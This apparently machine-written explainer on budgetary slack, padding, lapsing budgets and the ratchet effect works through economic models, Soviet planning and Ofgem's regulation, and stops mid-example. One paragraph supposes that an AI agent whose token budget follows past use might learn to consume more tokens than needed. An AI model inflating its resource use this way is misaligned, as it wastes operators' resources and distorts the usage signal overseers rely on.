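# Budgetary slack, padding and the ratchet effect in resource allocation

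## What budgetary slack and the ratchet effect are

Budgetary slack is the difference between the money an organisation gives a unit and the money the unit needs, or between the target it sets for the unit and what the unit could achieve. The ratchet effect is a response to budgets and targets that a funder or employer bases on the previous year's record. People can gain by holding back performance, or by spending more than they need, to keep the next year's terms easy. Researchers have looked for both in Soviet factories, American government agencies and ordinary companies.

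In the usual setting, a head office holds the money and several departments spend it. Each department knows things about its own needs and capacity that the head office does not, which economists call private information. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, study a simple version of the problem. A division manager knows exactly what production will cost and asks the head office for the funds. The head office knows only which costs are possible and how likely each one is, and it never learns the true cost.

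Many organisations practise participative budgeting, in which the unit that will have to keep to a budget helps to set it, because its managers know things that head office would otherwise have to guess. Stevens (2002) argues in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* that the firm can plan and coordinate better if managers pass on what they know without bias, but that a manager has reason to propose a budget that will be easy to meet, because superiors also use it to judge performance. The manager can mislead superiors about what the unit needs because they know less about it.

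Padding means deliberately asking for more than one expects to need. It is the most obvious source of slack, and accounting researchers often include the intention in their definition of slack. Church and colleagues, for example, adopt a definition of slack as the intentional understatement of revenues and capacity or overstatement of costs. But slack can also arise without padding. A department that honestly asked for 100 and then had a mild winter has slack in its heating budget. Padding can also leave a department with no slack. If head office expects padding and cuts every request by a tenth, a department that needs 90 and asks for 100 gets only what it needs, while an honest neighbour that needs 100 and asks for 100 gets 90. Slack is not always waste, since a reserve can absorb surprises.

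Ratcheting is the rule or habit of setting the next budget or target from past spending or performance. Weitzman (1980) wrote in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that almost all economic planning bases future targets partly on current performance. The name comes from a toothed wheel that turns only one way, but a ratcheted budget can fall as easily as it can rise. The adjustment rate, λ, is the share of the gap between actual use and the current budget that the funder carries into the next budget. Next year's budget equals this year's spending when λ is 1 and is unaffected by it when λ is 0.

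Writers do not always separate the target-setting rule from managers' response to it. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, use "the ratchet" for the rule, whereas Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, focus on the loss of effort the rule can cause. The distinction affects what the evidence can show. In 1980 David Granick, an economist who studied Soviet industry, presented statistics against the accepted view that Soviet planners raised targets in response to higher performance. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies to Granick, drawing partly on East German data in which planners adjusted targets after the event, partly in response to performance. This dispute is about whether planners ratcheted, and even a clear answer would leave open how far managers held back as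 a result.

### Hiding capacity and inflating use

The ratchet effect takes two forms. In one, people hide what they can do so that a performance target stays low. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes a salesperson with a quarterly goal of $250,000 who notices halfway through the quarter that sales are heading for $300,000 or $350,000. The boss will raise the goal if the salesperson makes it, so the salesperson will probably slow down.

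The classic definition, from Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole's *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), is similar. A central planner revises a firm's incentive scheme after observing its output, so the firm underproduces to avoid a more demanding scheme later. In their model, a productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is more likely to be unproductive, which is the basic reason it hides its productivity. The planner also makes no binding promise about the later scheme. If the planner could commit to ignoring what the firm's output reveals, the firm would no longer have this reason to hide its productivity.

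In the other form, people spend more to keep a budget high. They fear a smaller grant, whereas the salesperson feared a harder goal, and they manage their record of spending rather than output. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, observe that unspent money can signal a lack of need to those who set budgets, and that the signal is stronger when this year's spending is explicitly the baseline for next year's. Costs can also act as a signal in contracts. In the two-period model of Tirole and Laffont (1988), the principal (the party that offers the contract) observes the agent's first-period cost or profit, which depends on both ability and unseen effort, and then updates the terms. An agent with low costs therefore risks looking able and being given tougher terms.

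The two forms do different damage. When a salesperson slows down, the firm loses a sale that nobody sees, and the salesperson gives up some commission but also works less. A department that spends to protect its budget causes the organisation to lose real resources, and invoices record the spending. This second kind of loss is called overconsumption, which means using resources whose value for the present task is below their cost. The department has to find something to buy and perhaps explain the purchase, but it may also enjoy what it has bought. Because the drawbacks and benefits are so different, people who do one will not necessarily do the other. This matters because the formal literature mostly studies targets. Weitzman, Freixas and colleagues, and Matějka and colleagues all treat the problem as one of performance, and Liebman and Mahoney discuss the budget version only as an addition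 to their main argument.

One manager can have both motives. The CIA's *Management of the Soviet Industrial Enterprise* (1956) describes a hierarchy in which each enterprise drafted its own plan within objectives already fixed by the central authorities, and superiors judged every administrator by whether the unit met its goals. Administrators therefore pressed for tasks they could manage and enough resources to complete them. Both motives can also shape a single budget request, even without ratcheting. Church and colleagues point out that overstating costs gives a manager extra resources to consume as perquisites or leisure, and understating a target makes performance pay easier to earn.

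### A department over two years

An example shows why a sensible department might waste money. The department has a budget of 100 this year but needs only 60. Next year it will need either 60 or 100, with equal probability, and the head office will set next year's budget equal to this year's spending. The department loses 1 for each unit it needs but lacks, and 0.1 for each unit it wastes, because it has to find something to buy and risks an awkward question. It gives a loss next year 0.9 times the weight of the same loss this year.

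Suppose the department returns the 40 units it does not need. Next year's budget is then 60, which leaves the department 40 short half the time. The expected cost, discounted to this year, is 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18. If the department wastes the 40 instead, that costs 0.1 × 40 = 4 now, but next year's budget is 100 and the department is never short. Since 4 is less than 18, it wastes the money.

The choice depends on how much next year matters to the department and on the chance of real need. If next year counts for nothing, perhaps because the manager is about to leave, the department returns the money, since returning it costs nothing and wasting it still costs 4. It wastes the money once it counts next year's costs at more than 0.2 of this year's. If it counts them at 0.9, it wastes the money as long as the chance of needing 100 is above one in nine. A gentler rule lowers the expected cost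 of returning the money but may not change the decision. At λ = 0.5, returning 40 would lower next year's budget only to 80, and the expected cost would be 9, still more than 4. The general formula for overspending combines these same quantities.

The department has 40 units of slack this year because its need came in below its budget, although it never padded a request. Its fear of a cut is reasonable, because there is an even chance that it will need 100 next year, and the rule would leave it with 60 if it spent only 60 this year. Wasting the 40 units insures it against that shortfall, but the department loses 4 by doing so and the organisation loses the 40. Head office would not need the rule if it could see the department's true need each year, but it sees only that the department spent 100.

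### Budgets that lapse

Much of the discussion of departments rushing to spend before the year ends is about lapsing budgets rather than the ratchet effect. When a budget lapses, the department loses whatever it hasn't spent by the end of the period. People call this "use it or lose it" and often confuse it with the fear of a cut next year, but a lapsing budget encourages late spending even if next year's budget is already fixed.

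Liebman and Mahoney show this with a one-year model in which Congress grants an agency a budget to spend over two six-month periods. In each period the agency learns how valuable spending is then, and each extra dollar spent within a period adds less value than the last. In the first half, the agency does not know how valuable spending will be in the second, so it holds some money back. In the second half, it would gain nothing by returning money, while any further purchase still has some value, so it spends everything that is left. Some of that spending is worth less than the money costs society, which is how Liebman and Mahoney define waste. The model does not include next year's budget, and they add the ratchet effect separately, as something that may in practice strengthen the urge to spend.

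The two-year department helps to distinguish two causes of extra spending: fear of a budget cut and the loss of unspent money. Suppose the head office promises 100 next year whatever happens, but unspent money still lapses. Wasting 40 units would leave the department 4 worse off and protect nothing, so it returns them. If it could instead buy new chairs worth 0.1 to it for every unit spent, it would spend all 40 units on chairs, even though next year's budget is still secure. An auditor who saw a burst of purchases in the final month could not tell from the burst alone whether the department feared a cut or merely preferred chairs to nothing. Nor does a ratchet based on the year's total spending specifically reward late spending, since a unit wasted in March would raise next year's budget by as much as one wasted in December. The department may still delay its protective spending until it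 knows how much is left over.

The usual remedy for lapsing is carry-over, which is permission to keep some or all unspent money for the next period. Its effect depends on whether the funder also ratchets. In the original example, a department that could keep its 40 unspent units would add them to next year's grant of 60 and have 100 to spend. It would also have 100 next year if it spent everything this year, so saving brings it no extra money. The department would have no reason to waste the 40 units, but it would still buy chairs if it had a use for them. Liebman and Mahoney similarly conclude that agencies have no incentive to roll money over if Congress reduces their later budgets by a dollar for each dollar they roll over.

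### Where the terms come from

People noticed the behaviour before economists had a model of it. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (2014) cites workplace studies going back to 1931 that document "output restriction", in which workers jointly held down production and punished colleagues who broke the norm. The ratchet effect became prominent through the study of planned economies, especially Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). A Soviet factory that met or exceeded its plan could expect a higher target in later years, so its manager had less reason to push for output now. Weitzman modelled this mathematically in 1980, with the target-setting rule fixed in advance. Freixas and colleagues then let the planner choose again each period, and suggested that some form of ratchet effect should arise in any long relationship where one side learns about the other, including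 delegation within a firm and taxation.

The idea of slack came from the study of Western companies. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March used "organisational slack" for the difference between a firm's resources and the payments it must make to keep its members. Michael Schiff and Arie Lewin applied the idea to budgeting in *The Impact of People on Budgets* (1970), arguing that managers use their part in the budget process to bargain for slack. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already described in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964) how American federal agencies and Congress took last year's base largely for granted and argued over small changes to it. This base was a shared expectation that programmes would continue near their existing level of spending. An agency that spent well below that level put the expectation at risk, and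 so faced the same problem as a department that underspends its budget.

The same problem can arise for AI agents whose budgets depend on past use. A language model may have a token budget, which limits how many tokens (units of text) it can read or write for a task. If an operator sets the next budget based on how many tokens the model used on the last task, the model is in the same position as the department. Whether it learns to use more tokens than it needs should depend on how training shapes its policy, the learned rule by which it chooses actions. It should depend especially on whether the episode, the period over which training adds up rewards, is long enough to include the later budget.

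## Models of a single budget request

A funder that expects padding can cut every request, but not by the right amount, because it doesn't know who padded or by how much. The simplest models of this problem contain a single request, so the manager has no later budget to protect. The funder knows that the manager has a reason to exaggerate and sets the rules accordingly. Some slack still remains, because the rules that would remove it would cost the funder more than the slack does.

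### Why a funder puts up with slack

The standard model comes from Antle and Eppen's *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (1985). Only the manager knows what a project will cost, as in the budgeting problem that Church and colleagues study. The owner has to supply the money in advance, and the manager benefits from whatever the project does not need.

Suppose the project brings the owner 100 and costs anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. An owner who could see the cost would pay exactly that and earn 50 on average. An owner who can't see it might pay whatever the manager asks, up to 100, but then every manager would ask for 100 and the owner would earn nothing. Paying more for some requests than for others doesn't help, because a manager will make whichever request brings the most money. That leaves the owner one number to choose, a cap. The manager receives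 the cap if the project can go ahead on that amount, and nothing otherwise. (The owner could also fund expensive projects only some of the time, but with these numbers no such lottery beats a plain cap.)

If the cap is k, the project goes ahead with probability k/100 and then earns the owner 100 − k. Expected profit is k(100 − k)/100, which is highest at k = 50, where it equals 25. If the owner knew the cost and paid only that, expected profit would be 50. Half of the missing 25 is slack: the cost is below 50 half the time and then averages 25, which leaves the manager an average of 25 to spare, so expected slack is 12.5. The other 12.5 is lost because the project is refused whenever the cost is above 50, which happens half the time, although it would have earned the owner 25 on average.

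Moving the cap reduces one loss and increases the other. A cap of 60 would cut the loss from refused projects to 8, but it would raise slack to 18 and leave a profit of 24. Antle and Eppen call the refusal of worthwhile projects rationing. The trade-off explains why the same firm can overfund some projects and refuse other worthwhile ones, and why firms often demand a higher return from projects than the market rate of interest. At a cap of 50, the owner funds only projects that return at least double their cost, even though the example ignores interest and any project that returned more than its cost would be worthwhile.

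Honest reporting would not change these figures. Slack is 30 whether a manager whose project costs 20 asks for 50 or truthfully reports 20 and receives the flat 50 the owner has promised. If the owner broke the promise and cut the grant to 20, later managers would learn to ask for 50. To keep the promise, the owner also has to refuse projects that cost more than 50. Refusing a project that costs 70 means giving up a profit of 30, so the owner would like to make an exception. But once managers expect exceptions, they all ask for more, and the owner's profit falls back towards zero.

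The owner could pay managers a bonus to admit that their costs are low. The manager with a cost of 20 gives up 30 of slack by admitting it, so the bonus has to be worth as much to the manager as that slack. If the manager values slack as highly as cash, the bonus has to be 30 and the owner saves nothing. But if the manager would spend the slack on a larger office and values the office at half its price, a bonus of 15 is enough and the owner saves 15.

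Later work has qualified both parts of the result. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) contrast models of this kind, in which slack only benefits managers at the firm's expense, with an older view that slack gives an organisation room to innovate. An owner who held that view would set a higher cap. *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* adds the manager's effort to the model and finds that the owner should still ration capital when capital can replace effort, but that rationing is no longer the only rational policy when capital and effort make each other more productive.

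### Paying for an accurate target

Older Soviet bonus rules rewarded managers for arguing their targets down. To encourage honest reporting, the government began in 1971 to introduce a formula that let each enterprise choose its own target and paid a larger bonus for a more ambitious one. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman worked out what the formula would lead a manager to report.

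The planners first announce a tentative target, a bonus for meeting it and three rates. The enterprise may then choose a different target, and the planned bonus rises or falls by β for each unit of the change. After production, the enterprise earns α for each unit above its chosen target and loses γ for each unit below it. The rates must satisfy α < β < γ. Leaving out the tentative amounts, which don't affect the choice, an enterprise that reports a target r and produces y receives

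- βr + α(y − r) if it meets or beats the target
- βr − γ(r − y) if it falls short.

Suppose a manager's bonus is 2 for each unit of the reported target plus 1 for each unit produced above it, less 4 for each unit of shortfall. If the manager knows the enterprise can produce exactly 100 units, a report of 80 earns 160 for the target and 20 for the surplus, for a total of 180. A report of 100 earns 200, and a report of 120 earns 240 less a penalty of 80, which leaves 160. The accurate report earns the most because each hidden unit earns 1 instead of 2, while each overstated unit adds 2 to the bonus but incurs a penalty of 4.

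Managers rarely know their capacity exactly, and the formula then draws out something other than their average expectation. Let F be the probability that output falls short of the target. Raising the target by one unit brings in β. If output beats the target, the manager gives up the α that the unit would have earned as surplus, for a net gain of β − α. If output falls short, the manager pays γ on one more missing unit, for a net loss of γ − β. The best target balances the two:

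(1 − F)(β − α) = F(γ − β), so F = (β − α)/(γ − α).

With rates of 1, 2 and 4, F is one third, so the manager picks a target that the enterprise will miss one time in three. If output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 130, that target is 90, which is below the average output of 100. The expected bonus is 180 for a report of 90 and 177.5 for a report of 100. The name "truth-inducing" therefore slightly overstates what the formula does, but planners who know the rates can still interpret the report. They can also change the rates to get a different figure. For example, with γ at 3, the manager would report the median, which is 100 here.

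Weitzman suggests setting β at the value to the economy of a unit promised in advance, α at the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ at the loss from an unexpected one-unit shortfall. The penalty should then be heavy for basic materials, since a missed delivery of steel can stop many other factories. Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it, though Weitzman found no evidence that the planners had seriously analysed where to set them. A manager who dislikes risk will report less than the formula implies, and planners can't fully correct for this unless they know how strongly the manager dislikes it. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) examines risk aversion in more detail and also considers managers who pursue several objectives.

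If the manager's disutility from the extra work of making up a missing unit is less than the penalty of γ, the manager will do the work, and output will never fall below the target. That disutility then replaces γ in the formula for F.

The same formula works for budgets if y stands for the negative of cost. Weitzman proposed it for government contracts such as an experimental nuclear reactor, where the builder knows far more than the government about what the work will cost. A builder that paid some of any overrun but kept a smaller share of any saving would normally have a reason to estimate high, but under the three rates it would do best to reveal its own forecast at the outset.

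The formula doesn't solve Antle and Eppen's problem. An enterprise that can produce 100 earns 200, and one that can produce 50 earns 100, so the planners pay more to the more capable enterprise. Weitzman asks only how to get an accurate plan, whereas Antle and Eppen's owner also has to pay for it. Weitzman also assumes that the enterprise ignores any effect of its report on later targets, and leaves open how the scheme would work in practice.

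### Several divisions, one resource

Several divisions often compete for the same money or equipment from head office, and how much one of them should get depends on what the others could do with it. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for pay rules that would lead the managers of semi-independent units to send accurate information to the head of the organisation. Groves and Loeb (1979), in *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, studied a large company allocating funds among its divisions.

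In a Groves mechanism, each manager reports how much profit the division would make from each possible share of the resource, and head office chooses the allocation with the highest reported total. It then credits each manager with the division's actual profit, plus the profits the other divisions reported for that allocation, minus an amount that the manager's report can't affect. Because the manager's credit rises and falls with the total, a false report can only lead head office to choose an allocation that is worse for the manager. This is true whatever the other managers report, which makes honesty a dominant strategy.

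In a common version, head office subtracts from each division's credit the profit that the other divisions could have made without it. Each division pays, in effect, for the profit its share costs the others. Suppose three divisions want a test rig that is available for two weeks. Division C needs both weeks and would earn 100 from them. Divisions A and B need one week each and would earn 30 each. If all three report honestly, C gets the rig. Its charge is the 60 that A and B would have earned, which leaves it a credit of 40.

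A can't improve on this alone. If it claims 80, its claim and B's total 110, which is more than C's 100, so A and B each get a week. But A is then charged the 100 that C would have earned less the 30 that B reports, which comes to 70, while its week is worth only 30.

Suppose A and B agree to claim 100 each. Their combined claim of 200 easily beats C's. Head office calculates A's charge by taking what the others could have reported without A, which is 100, and subtracting the 100 that B reports now. The charge is zero, and B's is zero for the same reason, because each exaggeration hides the harm done by the other. A and B both gain 30 without having to pay each other, and the company earns 60 from the rig when it could have earned 100. Managers who have worked together for years could easily come to such an arrangement, so the guarantee against one dishonest manager gives less protection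 than it appears to.

A simpler alternative is to give every manager a share of the company's total profit. Honesty is then each manager's best choice as long as the others are honest too, which is a weaker guarantee than the Groves scheme provides. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* extends the analysis to managers who dislike effort. A modified Groves scheme still works if head office treats their effort as a cost to the firm, but profit sharing in general does not.

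These managers also need a reason to lie. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* points out that if managers don't care how much their divisions receive, head office can simply ask them, and that much of the literature of the time gave them no reason to care. A manager interested only in pay would have no motive to mislead an employer who paid a flat salary. An elaborate pay rule is useful only if managers want something besides pay, such as larger staffs or easier work, or if the company needs performance pay for some other reason.

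### Ofgem's menu for electricity networks

The British energy regulator, Ofgem, used a truth-inducing scheme with billions of pounds at stake. The companies that run local electricity networks are monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much each may spend and recover from customers. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the saving. It therefore has a reason to forecast higher costs than it expects, in order to obtain a larger allowance.

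Ofgem's answer was the Information Quality Incentive, introduced in 2004. In the version for the eight years from April 2015, Ofgem estimated each company's efficient costs and set that estimate at 100. The company's allowance was 75% of Ofgem's estimate plus 25% of the company's own forecast. A company that forecast 100 kept 60% of any saving and bore 60% of any overrun, and this share declined as the forecast rose, to 50% at 120. The company also received an upfront payment for a low forecast or paid a penalty for a high one.

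The matrix that Ofgem used in its 2014 decisions made an accurate forecast the best choice at every level of spending. For each £100 million of Ofgem's estimate, a company that expects to spend £100 million but forecasts £120 million receives an allowance of £105 million. It saves £5 million and keeps half, or £2.5 million, but also pays an upfront penalty of £1.8 million, which leaves £0.7 million. With an honest forecast of £100 million, it would have saved nothing but received an upfront reward of £1.7 million.

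| Actual spending | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** | −9.6 |

The differences along each row are small. A company that expects to spend 100 loses only 0.2 by forecasting 110. That loss would be enough to discourage padding if Ofgem's estimate were independent of the forecasts, but Ofgem based its estimate partly on a comparison of the companies' forecasts. If a forecast of 110 raised Ofgem's estimate by just 1%, the company would earn about 2.1, more than the 1.7 it could earn by forecasting honestly.

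Ofgem also changed the terms after the companies had submitted their forecasts. It had lowered its own cost estimates late in the process, so every company still in the scheme would have paid an upfront penalty. It then adjusted the matrix to let the better forecasters earn a reward. This cut the companies' combined upfront penalties by almost £290 million, but an appeal restored £78 million of that. The adjustment could not affect the forecasts already submitted, and adding the same amount to every entry in the matrix leaves the accurate forecast as the best choice. The change could still affect the next round if companies concluded that Ofgem would soften the penalties again.

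Ofgem's *RIIO-1 Electricity Distribution Summary Annual Report* (2025) reports that the companies spent £34.7 billion over the eight years, 2.8% less than their allowances of £35.8 billion. Five of the six ownership groups went through the forecasting scheme. The table compares their forecasts with their spending, with Ofgem's original estimate for each group set to 100. The last column is approximate because it assumes that nothing else changed the allowances.

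| Group | Forecast | Allowance | Spending against allowance | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity North West | 104 | 101 | −8.2% | 93 |
| Northern Powergrid | 110 | 102 | 0.0% | 102 |
| UK Power Networks | 113 | 103 | −10.2% | 93 |
| SP Energy Networks | 113 | 103 | +3.2% | 107 |
| SSEN | 107 | 102 | +2.7% | 105 |

All five appear to have spent less than they forecast, including the two that overspent their allowances. Padding could explain this, but the companies told Ofgem that demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected, that they had found cheaper ways to work, and that the pandemic had delayed projects. Spending to meet new demand was 27% under its allowance, while spending on running the networks was 11% over, partly because of storm damage. Padding everything evenly would not produce that split. The rules also rewarded companies for cutting costs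 after an honest forecast, so low spending doesn't prove that they expected it when they made their forecasts.

UK Power Networks forecast costs 13% above Ofgem's estimate, spent roughly 7% less than the estimate, and kept £470 million of the saving. Under the matrix, it would have earned more, by about 1% of Ofgem's estimate, if it had forecast roughly what it spent. Its high forecast makes sense if it expected higher costs or hoped to raise Ofgem's estimate. The sixth group, now National Grid Electricity Distribution, had its plan approved early and was outside the matrix. It kept 70% of any saving and spent 2% less than its allowance.

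Ofgem lost confidence in the scheme. The options it presented at a workshop in 2018 included heavier penalties for inaccurate forecasts and an end to the 75/25 average, and one aim was to make the matrix less sensitive to companies' influence (Ofgem, 2018). Utility Week later reported that Ofgem planned to drop the scheme from the next round of price controls as a failure. The consultancy Oxera (2020) describes the proposed replacement, in which a company's share of savings would depend on how confident Ofgem was about its costs, and a separate incentive would reward ambitious, high-quality business plans. Ofgem still cut companies' requests in a later round covering three energy sectors. It allowed 85% of the baseline spending requested, according to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, but we can't tell from the 15% cut how much of the request was padding.

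### Taking targets out of pay

Michael Jensen, an economist at Harvard Business School, wanted companies to stop tying pay to budgets. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen 2003) describes a typical bonus plan, in which a manager gets nothing extra below 80% of the target, a lump sum at 80%, and then a rising bonus up to a ceiling at about 120%. The manager gains by arguing for a low target, and superiors, who expect this, insist on a high one. Neither side has a reason to say what it expects, so the company loses the information it needs to coordinate its work. At one drinks company, a regional sales chief deliberately underpredicted demand to make the quarter's target easy to beat. The operations staff believed the forecast, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during the holiday season.

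Managers also manipulate results once the target is fixed. A maker of heavy equipment shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to record the sales in time for the bonus, then paid extra to finish them in a warehouse near the customer.

Jensen's remedy is linear pay, in which a manager earns the same amount for each extra unit of performance, with no threshold, lump sum or ceiling, regardless of the budget. The company can still use budgets for planning, and the manager loses nothing by giving an honest forecast.

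One objection is that a target also makes people work harder. Suppose a manager heading for 95 will receive £10,000 on reaching 100. The last five units are worth £2,000 each, far more than an affordable linear bonus would pay. Jensen quotes a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke, which reported positive results in about 90% of more than 500 studies of goal-setting. One survey of real organisations found that performance improved by an average of 16%. Locke suggested keeping goals for motivation but basing pay on performance.

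Jensen replies that these studies seldom measure the cost of gaming. If performance is P under straight-line pay and P* with a demanding target, the target is worth having only if P* minus the cost of gaming exceeds P. Jensen guesses that it usually doesn't, but admits that good statistical evidence is lacking. He puts the possible gain at 50–100% of productivity in the places affected, relying mainly on Donald Roy's 1952 account of a single machine shop. One shop is weak evidence for a claim about companies in general, and its lathe operators were limiting their output under piece rates, which is different from a manager padding a budget.

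One experiment in Jensen's paper poses a problem for both sides. Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues gave people tasks and let them report their own performance. Among people who had narrowly missed a goal, 48% of reports were false when reaching the goal paid money and 34.8% when it paid nothing. In similar circumstances, 14.8% of reports were false among people told only to do their best. Removing the payment reduced the lying, but much of it came from having a goal at all, so Locke's compromise would leave part of the problem in place.

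Jensen and Weitzman disagree about whether pay should depend on the target. Weitzman considered paying on output alone but rejected it for a planned economy, because factories need to know in advance what their suppliers will deliver. Paying on output alone gives the manager no reason to lie about future deliveries, but no reward for forecasting them carefully either. Weitzman's formula rewards accuracy by putting a kink in pay at the target, and Jensen wants to remove that kink. With rates of 1, 2 and 4, a manager about to miss the target gains 4 for each unit of sales pulled forward from next year, and loses only 2 by promising one unit less next year. The manager would gain from pulling sales forward even if each unit gained now lost the company almost two units later.

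Jensen's straight-line pay scheme also addresses only the padding that comes from pay. In Antle and Eppen's model, the manager has no bonus and pads the request because spare money is pleasant to have. That manager would ask for just as much under Jensen's scheme, unless the performance measure charged the division for the money it received and the manager's share of that charge outweighed the pleasure of spending it.

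## Models of budgets and targets that follow past use

Weitzman's bonus formula ignored later targets. In 1980 he added them in a model of an enterprise whose targets depend on its past output. The model shows how much of a bonus the enterprise later loses through the ratchet effect, and a similar calculation shows when a department gains by wasting money.

### How much of a bonus survives

In the simplest version, the manager earns b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it. Next year's target equals this year's target plus λ times the gap between this year's output and target. The manager discounts future pay at a rate of r a year.

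Suppose the manager produces one extra unit this year and changes nothing afterwards. The bonus rises by b now. Next year's target is λ higher, which costs the manager λb. Output has returned to its old level by then, so the planners let part of the increase go, and the target in the year after is only λ(1 − λ) higher. The year after that it is λ(1 − λ)² higher, and so on. Discounted to this year, the manager's losses add up to

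λb/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)b/(1 + r)² + … = bλ/(r + λ).

Subtracting this from b leaves the manager a net gain of b·r/(r + λ) from the extra unit. With r at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, the gain is b/6, so five-sixths of the incentive is lost. Without discounting, the later losses add up to b, so the bonus works like an interest-free loan from which the manager gains only the interest.

The ratchet can greatly reduce output. Suppose the first unit above normal output costs the manager 1 in effort, the second 2, the third 3, and so on, and the bonus is 6 per extra unit. The manager produces six extra units with a fixed target, but only one with the ratchet. Luck doesn't alter this choice, even though a lucky year also raises the next target, because the bonus and the next target each rise by a fixed amount per unit of output.

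The planners could restore the old effort by raising the bonus from 6 to 36. In the long run this might cost them little, since the target rises to meet output and the bonus paid shrinks towards zero. But the manager's pay would swing six times as much from year to year, and the basic salary would have to compensate for permanently harder work.

Frequent reviews make the problem worse. If the planners revise the target every month, with λ still at 0.5, the monthly discount rate is about 0.8% and less than 2% of the incentive remains. If they revise it every five years, a manager who produces one more unit in every year of the period keeps 55% of the incentive.

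The formula also relies on the penalty for falling below the target. Hollander, Haurie and L'ecuyer (1985), in *Ratchet Effects and the Cost of Incremental Incentive Schemes*, studied schemes that reward a firm for exceeding a norm based on its own past, such as the incentive for research spending that the United States introduced in 1981. They found that such schemes produce cycles and can lower performance. For example, if the norm is last year's figure and there is no penalty for a shortfall, a firm that spends 100 on research every year never earns a reward. If it alternates between 50 and 150, it spends the same on average but earns a reward on 100 every second year.

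### When wasting money pays

If a budget follows spending in the same way, one extra unit spent today raises later budgets by λ, λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)² and so on, provided later spending stays the same. The discounted total of these increases is λ/(r + λ) units of budget.

Let w be what it costs the department to waste a unit, and v what an extra unit of budget is worth to it in a later year. The department gains by wasting the unit if

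w < vλ/(r + λ).

With r at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, the fraction is 0.83. A department that values later budget at 0.3 per unit will waste money as long as wasting a unit costs it less than 0.25.

| Adjustment rate λ (with r = 0.1) | Share of the bonus that survives | Later budget gained per unit spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.91 |

Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 hardly reduces the reward for waste, because a slower rule gives a smaller increase next year but the increase lasts longer. It halved the reward in the two-year example only because that department had one later year to consider.

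The formula understates the temptation in one respect, because it treats later spending as fixed. Holding later output fixed is reasonable for a target, which doesn't prevent anyone from producing more, but a budget limits what a department can spend. If extra money is available in a year of real need, the department spends it, and that spending raises the next budget too.

Suppose the department needs the extra unit in a fraction p of years and loses 1 whenever it lacks it, so that v = p. Let V be the value of starting a year with one more unit of budget. In a year of need the unit is worth 1 and carries over in full, while in other years the funder takes back λ of it. So

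V = p + V(1 − λ(1 − p))/(1 + r).

Wasting a unit this year preserves λ units of next year's budget, worth λV/(1 + r) today. Solving for V turns the condition into

w < λp/(r + λ(1 − p)).

If the department needs the money every second year, the highest cost at which waste is still worthwhile rises from 0.42 to 0.71. If it needs the money one year in ten, the limit rises only from 0.083 to 0.091. The difference comes from how hard it is to recover a lost budget. When the funder forbids overspending, a department can't show through its spending that it needs more than it has, so under this rule its budget can fall but never rise.

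A department has no reason to spend wastefully to protect funds it will never need. If its budget is 100 and its needs never exceed 70, losing the other 30 does it no harm, so the ratchet removes that slack without encouraging waste.

Audits can reduce the incentive to waste. An auditor who catches half of the wasted units and removes them from the baseline halves the reward for waste, which lowers the limit in the first example from 0.25 to 0.125. Any penalty adds to w. But the auditor has to judge what the department needed, which the funder can't see, and the department can choose purchases that look useful.

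Managers who expect to leave care less about later terms. If a manager has a one-in-four chance of leaving each year, the effect is the same as raising the discount rate r from 10% to 47%. The later budget gained per unit spent falls from 0.83 to 0.52, and the surviving share of an output bonus rises from 17% to 48%. Rival employers can weaken the ratchet further. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) report that competition nearly eliminated it in their experiment.

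### Funders who use what they learn

Freixas and colleagues object that planners in practice rarely bind themselves to a fixed rule like the one in Weitzman's model. Roland (1990) makes the related criticism that planners in earlier models crudely adjust their expectations towards past results, whereas a rational planner would allow for the manager's reasons to hold back.

In an example with the kind of cost function that Freixas and colleagues use, a planner who decides afresh each year pays a factory 10 for each unit and charges it a fixed fee. Making y units costs a less able factory y²/2 and an able one y²/4. The less able factory makes 10 units, receives 100 and has costs of 50, so it will pay a fee of up to 50. The able factory makes 20 units, receives 200 and has costs of 100. A planner who can't tell them apart and wants both to operate charges 50, which leaves the able factory a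 profit of 50.

If the able factory makes 20 units in the first year, the planner recognises that it is able and raises the fee to 100, so its second-year profit is zero. If it makes only 10, it receives 100, has costs of 25, pays the fee of 50 and keeps 25. The planner takes it for a less able factory and leaves the fee alone. The second year is the last, so the factory no longer has a reason to hide its ability, and it earns 50. If it values second-year profit at 0.9 times first-year profit, imitating the less able factory is worth 25 + 45 = 70, compared with 50 for making 20 units in the first year.

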